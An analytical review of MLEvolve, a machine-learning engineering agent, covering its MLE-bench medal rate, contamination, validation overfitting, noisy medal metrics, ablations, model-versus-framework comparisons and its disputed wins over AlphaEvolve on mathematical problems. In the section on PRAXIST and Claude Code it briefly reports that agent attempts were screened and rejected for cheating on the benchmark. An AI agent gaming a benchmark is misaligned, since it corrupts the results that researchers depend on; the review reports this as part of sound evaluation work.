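OpenAI looked for it in two ways. In the first, researchers measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each contest. They gave it the contest's main page and five most popular discussion posts, and calculated the average probability it assigned to each successive piece of text. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to documents they have seen in training. GPT-4o scored no better on the contests that seemed most familiar to the base model.

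The researchers also rewrote all 75 task descriptions to remove the competitions' names, any mention of Kaggle and other recognizable details. AIDE with GPT-4o won medals in 8.5% of competitions with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones.

Neither result is strong evidence about MLEvolve. GPT-4o won so few medals that few could have come from memory. The margins of error also allow for an effect of about two percentage points, which would be a quarter of its medals. The second experiment disguised the descriptions but not the data, which a model might recognize from column names or file names. OpenAI's researchers say they can make no guarantees about future models.

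OpenAI found some warning signs even then. In early experiments, GPT-4's base model could continue the dataset from Kaggle's Titanic contest, which isn't in the benchmark, after seeing its first few rows. OpenAI also tried to test Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, but gave up because Google's software kept blocking answers for "recitation", meaning they were too close to existing text. The blocked text could have been ordinary boilerplate code. MLEvolve's main results come from a much later Gemini model, and nobody seems to have repeated either experiment with it.

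MLEvolve's prepared list of models is another possible source of contamination. People compiled it partly from competition sites, so it may reflect what won some of these contests. OpenAI's rules ask developers to disclose any partial or complete Kaggle solutions in an agent's prompts. A list of suitable models is much less than a solution, and Du and colleagues do disclose where it came from, but it makes general expertise harder to distinguish from knowledge of the test.

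The first retina draft uses DINOv3, which is much newer than the contest, and this is some evidence against simple copying. The model could still have learned in training which ways of preparing the photographs worked. Contamination probably affects the comparison with human competitors more than the ranking among agents, because rival agents rely on language models with similar training.

### Validation scores and test scores

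When a search like MLEvolve's picks the program with the highest validation score, part of that program's lead is usually luck. Suppose 100 programs would each classify 85% of all possible photographs correctly, and a run scores them on 660 validation photographs. Chance alone would typically move each score by about 1.4 percentage points. If the programs' errors were independent, the best of the 100 would score around 88.5% despite being no better than the others. In practice, the programs would make many of the same mistakes, so the effect would be smaller.

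Toledo and colleagues found that on the 22 low-complexity competitions, their agents' medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if the agents had chosen the final program by its test score. That is two or three more medals. No real selection method could recover all of them, because part of the gain comes from picking programs that were lucky on the test data.

The gap doesn't inflate MLEvolve's medal rate, because medals are based on test answers that the search has no access to. It probably lowers the rate, because some runs will find a medal-winning program but submit a different one. The larger risk is for people who use MLEvolve on their own data, because they would have only the validation score to go by, and it would tend to overstate how well the program performs.

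Toledo and colleagues attributed the gap to overfitting, in which a search adapts its programs to the quirks of the validation data. Several of the same researchers later tested that explanation with AIRA2. In one version of the agent, each program divided the data in its own way and reported its own score. That version's average submission beat about 57% of human entries after 24 hours and did not improve over the next two days.

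In the other version, the researchers fixed the division in advance, hid the validation answers and had separate software calculate the scores. The average medal rate was 71.8% after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72. This version did better even though its programs couldn't train on a fifth of the labeled data.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues then compared two ways of choosing the final program, one using the data that had guided the search and the other using data the search had not seen. The results were nearly the same. If the search had been adapting to peculiarities of the first set, the unseen data should have led to clearly better choices. They concluded that the earlier trouble came mostly from noisy evaluation. Some programs were scored on an easy split of the data, and some had bugs that produced perfect scores.

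MLEvolve is closer to the first version. Its programs print their own scores, and each one appears to define its own split of the data. The code review, the leakage check and the instruction to leave the split unchanged should all reduce the noise. But Du and colleagues don't compare validation scores with test scores, so it isn't clear how well these safeguards work. MLEvolve might win more medals with a fixed, hidden validation set, even with the same search.

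### Why medals are a noisy measure

In the medal rate, a submission just below the bronze threshold counts the same as one that finishes last, even though a tiny improvement could earn the first one a medal.

*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how this affects comparisons between agents. The paper is mainly about a small language model that predicts what a machine learning program will output, so that an agent doesn't have to run every candidate. To test the model, the researchers ran AIDE and five modified versions of it on 17 of the low-complexity competitions, three times each. The 306 final submissions won 31 gold medals.

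Seventeen of those golds came from one contest, on detecting insults in online comments. Only 50 teams had entered it, so a place in the top five was enough for gold. Nearly every submission from every version won gold there, so the contest doesn't help show which version is better. Twelve of the 17 competitions produced no gold, and nine produced no medals.

The contest on spotting cactuses in aerial photographs has the opposite problem. It had 1,221 teams, so the top 122 places earn a medal. But 150 teams had a perfect score, so any lower score earns no medal. A submission that scored 0.99996 out of 1 beat 87.7% of the teams but won no medal.

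Because so few competitions decide the medals, a ranking by medals can reverse the order that other measures give. Plain AIDE won six golds in 51 attempts, while a version that merged several candidate programs won three. But the merging version beat 47% of human entries on average, compared with 37% for plain AIDE, and produced valid submissions more often.

These agents used a much weaker language model than MLEvolve's, so MLEvolve's medals will depend on different competitions. The full benchmark also has more than four times as many competitions, so each one has less influence. But the margins at the top are narrow. MLEvolve won medals in 147 of its 225 runs (65.3%) and AIBuildAI in 142 of its 225 (63.1%), so five borderline results going the other way would erase the difference.

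The medal rate's standard error of 0.8 points covers only repeat runs on the same 75 competitions. A different selection of 75 could change the rate by considerably more. If each competition were an independent draw with a 65% chance of a medal, the typical variation would be about 5.5 points. This matters most for predicting how MLEvolve would do on other tasks, and less for rankings, because strong agents tend to succeed and fail on many of the same tasks.

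An alternative is a percentile measure like the beat ratio, which gives credit for every improvement. Hambardzumyan and colleagues used published results to compare several systems this way on their 30 competitions. They included MLEvolve's February version, which had half as much time as the others:

| System | Average percentile | Any medal | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CobraAgent | 72.7 | 78.9% | 16.7% |
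| MARS+ | 69.9 | 64.4% | 24.4% |
| FM-Agent 2.0 | 69.6 | 61.1% | 36.7% |
| AIBuildAI | 68.2 | 64.4% | 12.2% |
| MLEvolve, February version | 64.1 | 57.8% | 22.2% |
| PiEvolve | 54.1 | 54.4% | 27.8% |

The ranking depends heavily on the metric. MLEvolve is behind AIBuildAI in average percentile and total medals but well ahead in golds. PiEvolve, which had the same medal rate as MLEvolve on the full benchmark, is ten points behind MLEvolve in average percentile but ahead in golds.

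Percentiles also have a weakness, since small differences in score can change them a lot where human scores are close together. In a contest on converting written English into its spoken form, Ko and colleagues found that raising accuracy from 0.964 to 0.990 moved a submission from the 6th percentile to the 47th. Averaging over many contests reduces the effect of such jumps. Du and colleagues report average percentile for MLEvolve's June version only on selected groups of competitions, so its standing on this measure across all 75 is unknown.

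## Does the gain come from the design or from the language model?

Both the design and the language model matter. Improving the framework around the same model usually raises the medal count somewhat, while switching to a much stronger model in the same framework can double the medal rate. MLEvolve's own tests suggest that its design helps, but they are too small to show how much each part contributes.

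### Removing one part at a time

Du and colleagues ran ablations, removing one part of the system at a time, on the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite. One version replaced the graph search with plain Monte Carlo tree search, another had no memory, and a third had the model plan and write each program in a single answer. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Version | Medals | Golds | Beat ratio |
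|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 18 | 12 | 88.4% |
| Without graph search | 15 | 9 | 79.9% |
| Without memory | 15 | 11 | 81.9% |
| Without adaptive coding | 16 | 9 | 84.1% |

Each removal lowered the medal count by two or three, a drop that chance alone could easily produce. A sign test gives the probability of such a drop by chance. It counts only the competitions where exactly one of the two versions won a medal. If the missing part made no difference, each of those competitions would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain.

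Suppose removing the memory lost three medals and gained none. Three coin tosses all land the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25, so a result this lopsided would occur in one experiment out of four even if the memory were useless. Any other way to reach a net loss of three medals is weaker evidence. For example, four losses and one gain would give a probability of 0.375. For adaptive coding, where the net loss was two medals, the probability is at least 0.5. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05, which would take six losses and no gains.

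Du and colleagues ran the main experiment three times but don't say how many times they ran the ablations. They almost certainly ran each version once, because every medal and gold figure in the table is a whole number of competitions, and averages over three runs would usually include thirds.

The full system's results vary little between runs, which is some evidence that the design contributes to the gain. In the main experiment, the reported average and standard error imply that it won 17, 18 and 18 medals on these same competitions. A fall to 15 is therefore probably more than ordinary variation, unless the weakened versions are much less stable.

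Judging by the gold counts, the parts may help in different ways. Without memory, MLEvolve won three fewer medals overall but only one fewer gold. Without adaptive coding, it won two fewer medals overall and three fewer golds, which would make sense if small, controlled edits mainly improve programs that are already good. But these differences also involve only a few competitions.

The beat ratio uses more of the data because every competition affects it. It fell by 8.5 points without the graph search, 6.5 without the memory and about four without adaptive coding. But with 22 competitions, a single submission that drops from first place to last lowers the average beat ratio by 4.5 points, so two of these could account for the entire effect of removing the graph search. Scores for each competition would show whether that happened, but Du and colleagues report only the averages.

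They also tested five smaller mechanisms on nine competitions, three of them from the low-complexity group, four from the medium group and two from the high group:

| Version | Medals out of 9 | Beat ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 6 | 82.4% |
| Without review of a stalled branch's own history | 3 | 75.0% |
| Without ideas from other branches | 5 | 75.9% |
| Without the late focus on the top three programs | 5 | 71.4% |
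| Without the prepared list of models | 4 | 76.1% |
| Without the running record | 4 | 73.6% |

Du and colleagues conclude that reviewing a branch's own history is the most critical part of the search, because removing it halved the medals. The sign test again gives a p-value of 0.25 at best. The beat ratio instead fell furthest, by 11 points, when the late focus on the top three programs was removed, although that change lost only one medal. With nine competitions, one submission falling from first place to last would lower the ratio by the same amount. The order of importance is therefore very uncertain.

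All eight weakened versions did worse than the full system, which is more persuasive than any single comparison. But this is weaker evidence than eight separate experiments, because each table compares its weakened versions with a single run of the full system. If that run scored well by chance, every part tested against it would look useful.

Nobody has published a version of MLEvolve with all three main parts removed. If the parts' effects simply added up, they would account for eight of the 18 medals, but they probably overlap, since the memory and the graph search both carry ideas between branches. No single part can explain most of the progress since 2024. Even without the graph search, MLEvolve won 15 medals on these competitions, while AIDE with o1-preview had averaged about eight.

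### Four language models inside MLEvolve

Du and colleagues also ran MLEvolve with four backbone models on eight competitions. Higher scores are better except in author identification:

| Competition | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-Pro | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.8984 | 0.8999 | **0.9032** | 0.8905 |
| Catheter X-rays | **0.9638** | 0.9568 | 0.9614 | 0.8880 |
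| Melanoma | 0.9252 | 0.9045 | **0.9294** | **0.9294** |
| Tweet sentiment | 0.7136 | **0.7216** | 0.7136 | 0.7195 |
| Author identification | **0.2175** | 0.2324 | 0.2189 | 0.2305 |
| Pizza requests | 0.6992 | **0.7888** | 0.7782 | 0.7649 |
| Whale calls | **0.9947** | **0.9947** | 0.9938 | 0.9934 |
| Sound tagging | 0.7400 | 0.6766 | 0.6838 | **0.7586** |

No model dominated. Gemini and GPT-5.5 each had or shared the best score on three competitions, and DeepSeek and Kimi each did so on two. DeepSeek had the highest beat ratio on images, GPT-5.5 on text and Kimi on audio. Gemini, the model used for the 65.3% result, led in none of these three groups.

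MLEvolve therefore doesn't depend on one company's model. But the test can't separate the effect of the design from that of the model, because all four models were strong and fairly recent. Including a much weaker model, or running the same four in a simpler framework, would have been more informative.

### Different frameworks on the same model

Several teams built their agents on the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, which allows a rough comparison of frameworks. *ScienceFlow* (2026), a paper from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, includes a copy of OpenAI's leaderboard from August 2026. These are the relevant entries, with the time limits:

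| Framework | Hours | Medal rate | Medals per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiEvolve | 12 | 52.0% | 39.0 |
| MLEvolve, February version | 12 | 61.3% | 46.0 |
| MARS | 24 | 56.0% | 42.0 |
| PiEvolve | 24 | 61.3% | 46.0 |
| MARS+ | 24 | 62.7% | 47.0 |
| FM-Agent 2.0 | 24 | 64.4% | 48.3 |

With 12 hours each, MLEvolve won seven more medals per run than PiEvolve, a gap far larger than the usual variation between runs. PiEvolve needed twice as long to catch up, and MARS+ won only one more medal than MLEvolve in twice the time. The comparison isn't exact because PiEvolve also used GPT-5 for some of its work, its figures count missing runs as failures, and the teams used different machines. Still, frameworks using nearly the same model differ by several medals, and MLEvolve is among the better ones for its time limit.

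FM-Agent is a clearer case because one team improved its framework without changing the model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the first version had a medal rate of 43.6% and version 2.0 reached 59.6%, a gain of 12 medals. Moving version 2.0 to Gemini 3 Pro added fewer than four more medals.

AIDE's entries point to the language model instead. The same framework won medals in 3.3% of competitions with Llama 3.1 405B, 8.6% with GPT-4o and 17.1% with o1-preview. A weak model limits what any framework can do, and because AIDE's search is simple, its result with o1-preview depended mostly on the model.

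### Higher scores since June

Two systems described in August 2026 scored higher than MLEvolve. One of them, PRAXIST, came with a baseline that did so as well: Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. The four systems ran under quite different conditions:

| System | Language model | Hours | GPUs | Runs | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 12 | One H200 | 3 | 65.3% |
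| ScienceFlow | DeepSeek-V4-Flash preview | 24 | Up to two | 3 | 70.2% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 24 or 36 | Up to eight H100 jobs at once | 1 | 73.3% |
| PRAXIST | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 or 36 | Up to eight H100 jobs at once | 1 | 80.0% |

#### ScienceFlow

ScienceFlow leaves most research decisions to the language model. The framework saves complete copies of the agent's working folder, including trained models and intermediate results. At certain points, the model decides whether to continue from the current copy or return to an earlier one. Separate software assigns the GPUs and stops jobs that seem unlikely to produce anything useful in the time left.

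ScienceFlow's three runs won 54, 53 and 51 medals, compared with MLEvolve's average of 49. Its agent never saw test grades, so the two results are comparable in that respect. All of the gain came from the medium-complexity group, where ScienceFlow averaged 28.3 medals out of 38 and MLEvolve 24.3. Huawei's team used a corrected version of the spoken-commands competition, but one competition can't explain a gap of nearly four medals.

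Hardware might explain the difference between ScienceFlow and MLEvolve. The team estimated that ScienceFlow would have won medals in 63.6% of competitions with one GPU, slightly below MLEvolve's rate. They appear to have subtracted every medal from the six competitions in which ScienceFlow used two GPUs. It might still have won some of those medals with one GPU, so 63.6% is probably too low.

A stronger language model is a less likely explanation for the gain, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash is one of the cheaper models. In a side test on one competition, it cost about $0.10 per run, while GLM-5.1 cost $5.81 and scored higher.

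*ScienceFlow* also has better ablations than the MLEvolve paper, with three runs of each version on the 22 easier competitions. The full system won medals in an average of 17.7 competitions. The average fell to 14.7 when the model could not choose a saved copy to return to, and to 15.3 without the software that manages GPU jobs. The full system and the version without saved copies each varied by only about half a medal between runs, so letting the model return to a saved copy almost certainly helps on these competitions. On the retina task, the job manager also cut the median time to a first medal from 8.1 hours to 5.2.

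ScienceFlow's advantage over general coding agents was smaller on another set of tasks. Huawei's team gave five frameworks the same DeepSeek model, two hours and a fixed number of submissions for 12 scientific design problems, such as choosing promising protein sequences. On a scale where random choices score 0 and the best possible choices score 100, ScienceFlow scored 54.4, Pi and Claude Code both about 51.4, Codex 50.4 and OpenCode 44.2. Each framework attempted each problem only once, so the order of the top four could easily change in a repeat run.

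#### PRAXIST and its Claude Code baseline

PRAXIST, from Sapient Intelligence, runs groups of agents in successive generations. After each generation, other agents review the results and decide which findings the next group should build on, check or avoid. *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) reports 60 medals out of 75, including 49 golds.

PRAXIST's 80.0% is not directly comparable with MLEvolve's 65.3%. For each competition, Li and colleagues report the attempt with the highest official test score among those that passed their integrity check, whereas MLEvolve has to choose its final program using validation scores alone. Toledo and colleagues' agents would have gained 9 to 13 points from choosing by test score. Subtracting that gain from PRAXIST's result would leave about 67% to 71%, close to ScienceFlow. This estimate is rough, and PRAXIST's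 gain could be larger because it made so many attempts, of which the integrity check rejected 90,423.

PRAXIST also had far more computing power. It could run eight single-GPU experiments at once for at least 24 hours, which allows up to 192 GPU-hours per competition, compared with 12 for MLEvolve. Li and colleagues completed only one sweep of the benchmark, so they can't say how much the total would vary from one sweep to the next.

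The Claude Code baseline may be the more important result for judging MLEvolve's design. Claude Code gives the language model tools for editing files and running commands, and the model decides what to do, with no built-in search method for Kaggle competitions. With Claude Opus 4.8, it won 55 medals, 34 of them gold. Five competitions had no accepted score after a screen for serious cheating, and Li and colleagues counted them as failures.

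Two specialized systems on the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6, AIBuildAI and Iris, had reached 63.1% and 64.9%, so a general agent on a newer model beat both of them and MLEvolve. But the general agent ran on the same large pool of GPUs as PRAXIST, and nobody has published its score with one GPU and 12 hours. It won 18 medals in the low-complexity group, close to MLEvolve's average of 17.7. Most of its lead came from the medium group, where it won 29 medals to MLEvolve's 24.3.

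PRAXIST and Claude Code are closer in direct comparison than in medal totals. Of the 70 competitions where both had a score, Claude Code did better in 36 and PRAXIST in 33, with one tie. PRAXIST's clearest advantage was cost, since it spent about $41 per competition on its language model and Claude Code spent about $512. A more elaborate framework seems to have let a much cheaper model match an expensive one, helped by how Li and colleagues selected the results.

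### Changing the framework one part at a time

In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment. They built a simple agent, changed one part of its memory at a time and tested each version with three language models. The tasks included ten MLE-bench competitions, with 100 attempts at each.

The plain version kept only the most recent attempts in the prompt, about six on average. The most successful change, called folding, replaced every earlier attempt with a short summary and let the model open the full record of any attempt. With folding, the prompt covered 42 attempts on average and was a third shorter.

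Tam and colleagues scored the results on a scale where 0 is a submission with no useful predictions and 100 is the gold medal threshold:

| Language model | Plain version | With folding | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 70.5 | 76.1 | 5.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 86.1 | 89.7 | 3.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 93.2 | 94.7 | 1.5 |

Switching from the weakest model to the strongest added nearly 23 points in the plain version, four times as much as folding added for any model. gpt-oss-120b with folding still scored well below GPT-6 Luna without it.

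The gain from folding shrinks as the models get stronger, but the stronger models also had less room to improve. Folding closed about 19% of the remaining distance to gold for gpt-oss-120b, 26% for GPT-6 Luna and 22% for GPT-6 Sol. Its relative benefit was fairly steady, so the smaller absolute gains don't necessarily mean that frameworks will soon stop mattering. On a second benchmark, which involves writing faster GPU code and has no gold threshold, folding helped all three models, and GPT-6 Luna gained the most.

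The experiment also supports MLEvolve's choice to keep a separate record of each attempt in memory. Folding, which also keeps attempts separate, improved results by 8.6% on average. Merging older attempts into a single running summary used about as much text but improved results by only 0.3%. MLEvolve differs from folding in that it retrieves a few relevant records instead of listing them all.

Tam and colleagues then combined folding with a rule that deletes unused lessons, and named the result MLEvolver. It is a different system from MLEvolve, built by a different group. On the 22 easier competitions, with GPT-6 Sol and 100 attempts, MLEvolver won 16 medals, OpenEvolve 14 and AIDE 13. MLEvolver's lead over AIDE is three medals, so the sign test again gives a p-value of 0.25 at best. On the scale based on the gold threshold, MLEvolver and AIDE were about 1.4% apart.

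These medal counts aren't comparable with MLEvolve's, because the agent learned its submission's test score after every attempt. But they suggest how much a better model can improve an old framework's results. AIDE won 13 medals here, up from about eight with o1-preview and without that feedback.

### Keeping the framework and training the model

Four months after the MLEvolve paper, some of the same researchers tried the reverse experiment in *MLExpert* (Du, Shi et al., 2026), keeping the framework the same and training the language model. They started from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model with 35 billion weights. Their framework stores programs and supplies tools, but it has no equivalent of MLEvolve's formulas and timetable. The model decides which program to revisit and when to change direction.

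The training had three stages, and the researchers tested the model on the 22 easier competitions after each:

| Stage | Medal rate | Medals per run |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.9% | 8.3 |
| After imitating general coding and tool use | 47.0% | 10.3 |
| After imitating machine learning experiments by larger models | 62.1% | 13.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 72.7% | 16.0 |

In the last stage, the model trained on other competitions and received a reward after each experiment. The reward depended mainly on whether the submission would have earned a medal, and it applied to every decision since the previous experiment. The researchers excluded any training task that overlapped with MLE-bench.

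Before this final stage, the model improved its score in the bird-call competition from 0.60 to 0.88 during a run. Afterward, it started at about the same level but reached 0.964, above the gold threshold of about 0.935. It moved from simple sound features to fine-tuning a large audio network, then adjusted the training schedule. The model had itself learned to look for a new approach when progress stalls, whereas MLEvolve uses search rules to push the model to do so.

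Training alone added nearly eight medals, more than twice the number lost by removing any one part of MLEvolve. Most of the improvement also carried over to Claude Code, where the medal rate rose from 42.4% to 69.7%.

In the MLExpert paper, Du and colleagues also tested other models, both in their own framework and in a general coding agent:

| Language model | MLExpert's framework | General coding agent |
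|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 37.9% | 42.4% (Claude Code) |
| Ornith-1.5-35B-A3B | 39.4% | 47.0% (Claude Code) |
| Nex-N2.5-mini | 47.0% | 36.4% (Claude Code) |
| MiniMax M3 | 68.2% | 54.5% (Codex) |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7% | 68.2% (Codex) |
| Kimi-K3 | 72.7% | 72.7% (Claude Code) |
| GLM-5.3 | 72.7% | 77.3% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.3% | 72.7% (Codex) |
| MLExpert | 72.7% | 69.7% (Claude Code) |

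In the first column, scores vary by almost 40 points depending on the model. Within a row, changing the framework shifts the score by about six points on average, and neither type of framework is consistently better. MLExpert's framework did better with five models and worse with three. Several of these differences amount to a single medal, and the results for the larger models seem to come from one run each.

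This comparison understates what frameworks can do, since both kinds leave the strategy to the model. It doesn't include a framework with a search as structured as MLEvolve's.

### A rough estimate for MLEvolve

The MLExpert results still allow an indirect estimate, because those runs had the same time limit and type of GPU as MLEvolve's. GPT-5.5 won 15 medals in Codex and 16 in MLExpert's framework, while MLEvolve averaged 17.7 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the two language models are about equally good at this work, MLEvolve's design adds roughly two or three medals out of 22 compared with a simpler framework. The test on eight competitions is consistent with that assumption but too small to confirm it.

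Newer models have closed much of this gap. GLM-5.3 in Claude Code won 17 medals, less than one behind MLEvolve, with no specialized search. A later model would probably improve MLEvolve too, so this result doesn't mean its design has stopped helping.

The easier competitions may also be a poor test of the design or the language model. MLEvolve, PiEvolve, FM-Agent 2.0, Iris and ScienceFlow all averaged 17.7 medals on them, using four different main language models. These systems have probably won most of the medals within reach, so a better design or model could add few more. Their results differ much more on the medium-complexity competitions, where averages range from about 22 to 28 medals.

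A direct test would run MLEvolve and Claude Code with the same language model on those 38 competitions, three times each, with one H200 and 12 hours per run. That would take at most 2,736 GPU-hours, about as much as MLEvolve's main experiment.

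## Did it beat AlphaEvolve at mathematics?

On paper, MLEvolve beat AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's agent for discovering algorithms. It scored better on 14 of 15 mathematical problems and had the best score of all the compared systems on 11. But most of its gains are tiny, and the largest may come from comparing two different quantities.

### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve improves programs in a loop similar to MLEvolve's. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues explain in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that a person supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and a function that scores any result. Each prompt to the language model includes several earlier programs.

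In the mathematics problems, the goal is usually to find a construction, such as an arrangement of circles or a set of whole numbers, that scores better than any known one. AlphaEvolve often writes a program to search for the construction instead of producing it directly. Each program has a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. Early programs tend to make large gains from a random start, while later ones fine-tune a nearly finished construction.

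Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems this way. It matched the best known construction for about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%.

These problems suit automated search because a short program can check any proposed answer. They also avoid the gap between validation and test scores that MLEvolve faces on Kaggle, because the score during the search is also the final score.

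In the circle-packing problem, for example, the task is to place 26 circles inside a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A simple arrangement, with 25 equal circles in a five-by-five grid and a small one in a gap, gives a total of about 2.541. The record before AlphaEvolve was 2.634. A program checks an answer by confirming that every circle lies inside the square and that none of the 325 pairs overlap.

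The kissing number is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is six in two dimensions and 12 in three, but nobody knows what it is in 11. The best known arrangement in 11 dimensions had 592 spheres until AlphaEvolve found one with 593.

### The 15 scores

Du and colleagues took 15 problems from AlphaEvolve's list and compared MLEvolve with published results. Their table has two columns for AlphaEvolve, one for the original 2025 results and one for those in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later paper by Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner. The other three systems are SimpleTES, which searches by scoring many candidates; TTT-Discover, which keeps training its language model while it works on a problem; and OpenEvolve, an open-source system modeled on AlphaEvolve.

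The table below sorts the problems by how much MLEvolve improved on AlphaEvolve's original score. The last column gives the best score from SimpleTES, TTT-Discover or OpenEvolve, where one exists.

| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | MLEvolve | Gain | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums and differences 1 | Higher | 1.1480 | 1.1902 | 3.7% | 1.1440 (SimpleTES) |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8963 | 0.9054 | 1.0% | 0.9627 (SimpleTES) |
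| Third autocorrelation inequality, variant | Lower | 1.4688 | 1.4588 | 0.68% | – |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50529 | 1.50286 | 0.16% | 1.50286 (TTT-Discover) |
| Third autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.4556 | 1.4549 | 0.05% | 1.4537 (SimpleTES) |
| Hexagons in a hexagon | Lower | 3.9301 | 3.9285 | 0.04% | 3.931 (SimpleTES) |
| Sums and differences 2 | Higher | 1.15842 | 1.15855 | 0.01% | – |
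| Minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380923 | 0.380897 | 0.007% | 0.380868 (SimpleTES) |
| Circles in a square | Higher | 2.635863 | 2.635983 | 0.005% | 2.635983 (SimpleTES) |
| Heilbronn problem, convex regions | Higher | 0.03093689 | 0.03093721 | 0.001% | – |
| Ratio of longest to shortest distance, squared | Lower | 12.889266 | 12.889230 | 0.0003% | – |
| Circles in a rectangle | Higher | 2.3658321 | 2.3658324 | 0.00001% | – |
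| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3520991044225 | 0.3520991044160 | Eleventh decimal | – |
| Heilbronn problem, triangles | Higher | 0.03652988988003016 | 0.03652988988003020 | Sixteenth decimal | – |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 592 | One sphere worse | – |

Only three gains exceed half a percent. Two of them are on the autocorrelation problems, which concern how much a function must overlap with shifted copies of itself.

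At the other extreme is the Heilbronn problem for triangles, which involves placing points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. MLEvolve leads by 0.00000000000000004. Standard 64-bit numbers the size of these scores change in steps about a sixth as large as that lead, so doing the same arithmetic in a different order could account for all of it. Du and colleagues count this as a win, but it is effectively a tie.

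Small gains aren't always trivial in this field. AlphaEvolve's improvement on mathematician Paul Erdős's minimum overlap problem was only about 0.000002. MLEvolve improved on AlphaEvolve's result by roughly ten times that amount, but SimpleTES and TTT-Discover did even better.

MLEvolve's 592 spheres only equal the record from before AlphaEvolve. Results in this problem are whole numbers of spheres, so they can't be improved by a few decimal places.

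### Who was missing from the comparison

The claim of "best on 11" depends heavily on which systems had attempted each problem. The table in the MLEvolve paper has five columns of rival results for 15 problems, and 34 of those 75 cells are empty.

On eight problems, AlphaEvolve is the only rival. MLEvolve won seven of these, losing only on the kissing number. On the other seven, it won four and lost three. Three of those four wins are weaker than they look:

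- On circle packing in a square, the paper lists SimpleTES's score to six decimals, and MLEvolve's is identical that far.
- On the first autocorrelation inequality, MLEvolve beat TTT-Discover by 0.00000002.
- On the first sums-and-differences problem, the scores probably don't measure the same thing.

The win on packing hexagons is clearer, with 3.9285 against AlphaEvolve's 3.9301.

Only three problems have scores in all five rival columns. MLEvolve came first on one of them, the first autocorrelation inequality, and third on minimum overlap. On the second autocorrelation inequality, its score of 0.905 beat only AlphaEvolve's original score, and later AlphaEvolve work had already reached 0.961. MLEvolve beat the better of AlphaEvolve's two scores on 13 of the 15 problems.

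### What does 1.190 measure?

MLEvolve's biggest gain is on the first sums-and-differences problem. Mathematicians study two quantities under that name, and the table appears to mix them.

Both start from a set of whole numbers, such as {0, 1, 3}. Adding any two members of this set, or a member to itself, gives six distinct sums (0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6). Subtracting any member from any other, or from itself, gives seven distinct differences (−3 to 3).

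The first quantity, C, compares how fast the two lists grow relative to the size of the set:

C = log(sums ÷ size) / log(differences ÷ size)

The second is a bound on an exponent called θ. Zheng (2025), in *Sums and differences of sets*, gives the formula for a set that contains zero and no negative numbers:

θ ≥ 1 + log(differences ÷ sums) / log(2 × largest member + 1)

The two formulas reward opposite properties, as two small sets show:

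| Set | Sums | Differences | C | Bound on θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1, 3} | 6 | 7 | 0.82 | 1.08 |
| {0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12, 14} | 26 | 25 | 1.03 | 0.99 |

C exceeds 1 only for sets with more sums than differences, and the bound on θ exceeds 1 only for sets with more differences than sums, so no set can exceed 1 on both.

*Settling the Optimal Exponent Relating Sumsets and Difference Sets* (Lin and Li, 2026) lists published values of C. SimpleTES's value, 1.1440, matches its entry in the MLEvolve paper, but AlphaEvolve's value, 1.1219, doesn't match its entry of 1.148. The 1.148 is much more likely to be a bound on θ, because it lies between the earlier record for θ (1.1446) and AlphaEvolve's best result (1.1584). So the row very probably compares SimpleTES's C with AlphaEvolve's θ.

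It is unclear whether MLEvolve's 1.190 is a bound on θ. If it is, it would beat Zheng's 2025 record of 1.173077 and be a notable mathematical result, but Du and colleagues don't present it as one. They also list only 1.1585 on the second sums-and-differences problem, where AlphaEvolve's entry is its best bound on θ. That would be odd if they had a set that gives 1.190, since it would improve that bound too.

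The figure of 1.190 is more plausible if it is a value of C. Lin and Li report that an AI agent's unaided search among finite sets raised C from about 1.14 to 1.21, so MLEvolve could plausibly have reached 1.190. It would then have beaten AlphaEvolve's 1.1219 by about 6%, a larger gain than the one in the table. A third possibility is that the scoring program contains a mistake.

Anyone with the set could settle this by counting its sums and differences. But Du and colleagues give neither the formula nor the set in the paper, and they don't seem to have released a copy elsewhere. Until they do, the 3.7% gain shouldn't count as evidence that MLEvolve beat AlphaEvolve.

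Such records are no longer needed to determine how large C can be. In July 2026, Lin and Li proved that C can get arbitrarily close to 2, and earlier work had shown that it can't reach 2.

### Records outside the table

The MLEvolve paper compares MLEvolve's scores only with those of some other AI systems, so a "best" score there is not necessarily a world record.

In the clearest case, the second sums-and-differences problem, MLEvolve raised AlphaEvolve's bound on θ from 1.15842 to 1.15855. A year earlier, Robert Gerbicz had reached 1.173050 with an explicit set of more than 10<sup>43,546</sup> numbers, and Zheng improved that slightly by working out what happens as such sets grow without limit. MLEvolve's score is about 0.0145 below Zheng's, a gap more than 100 times its gain over AlphaEvolve.

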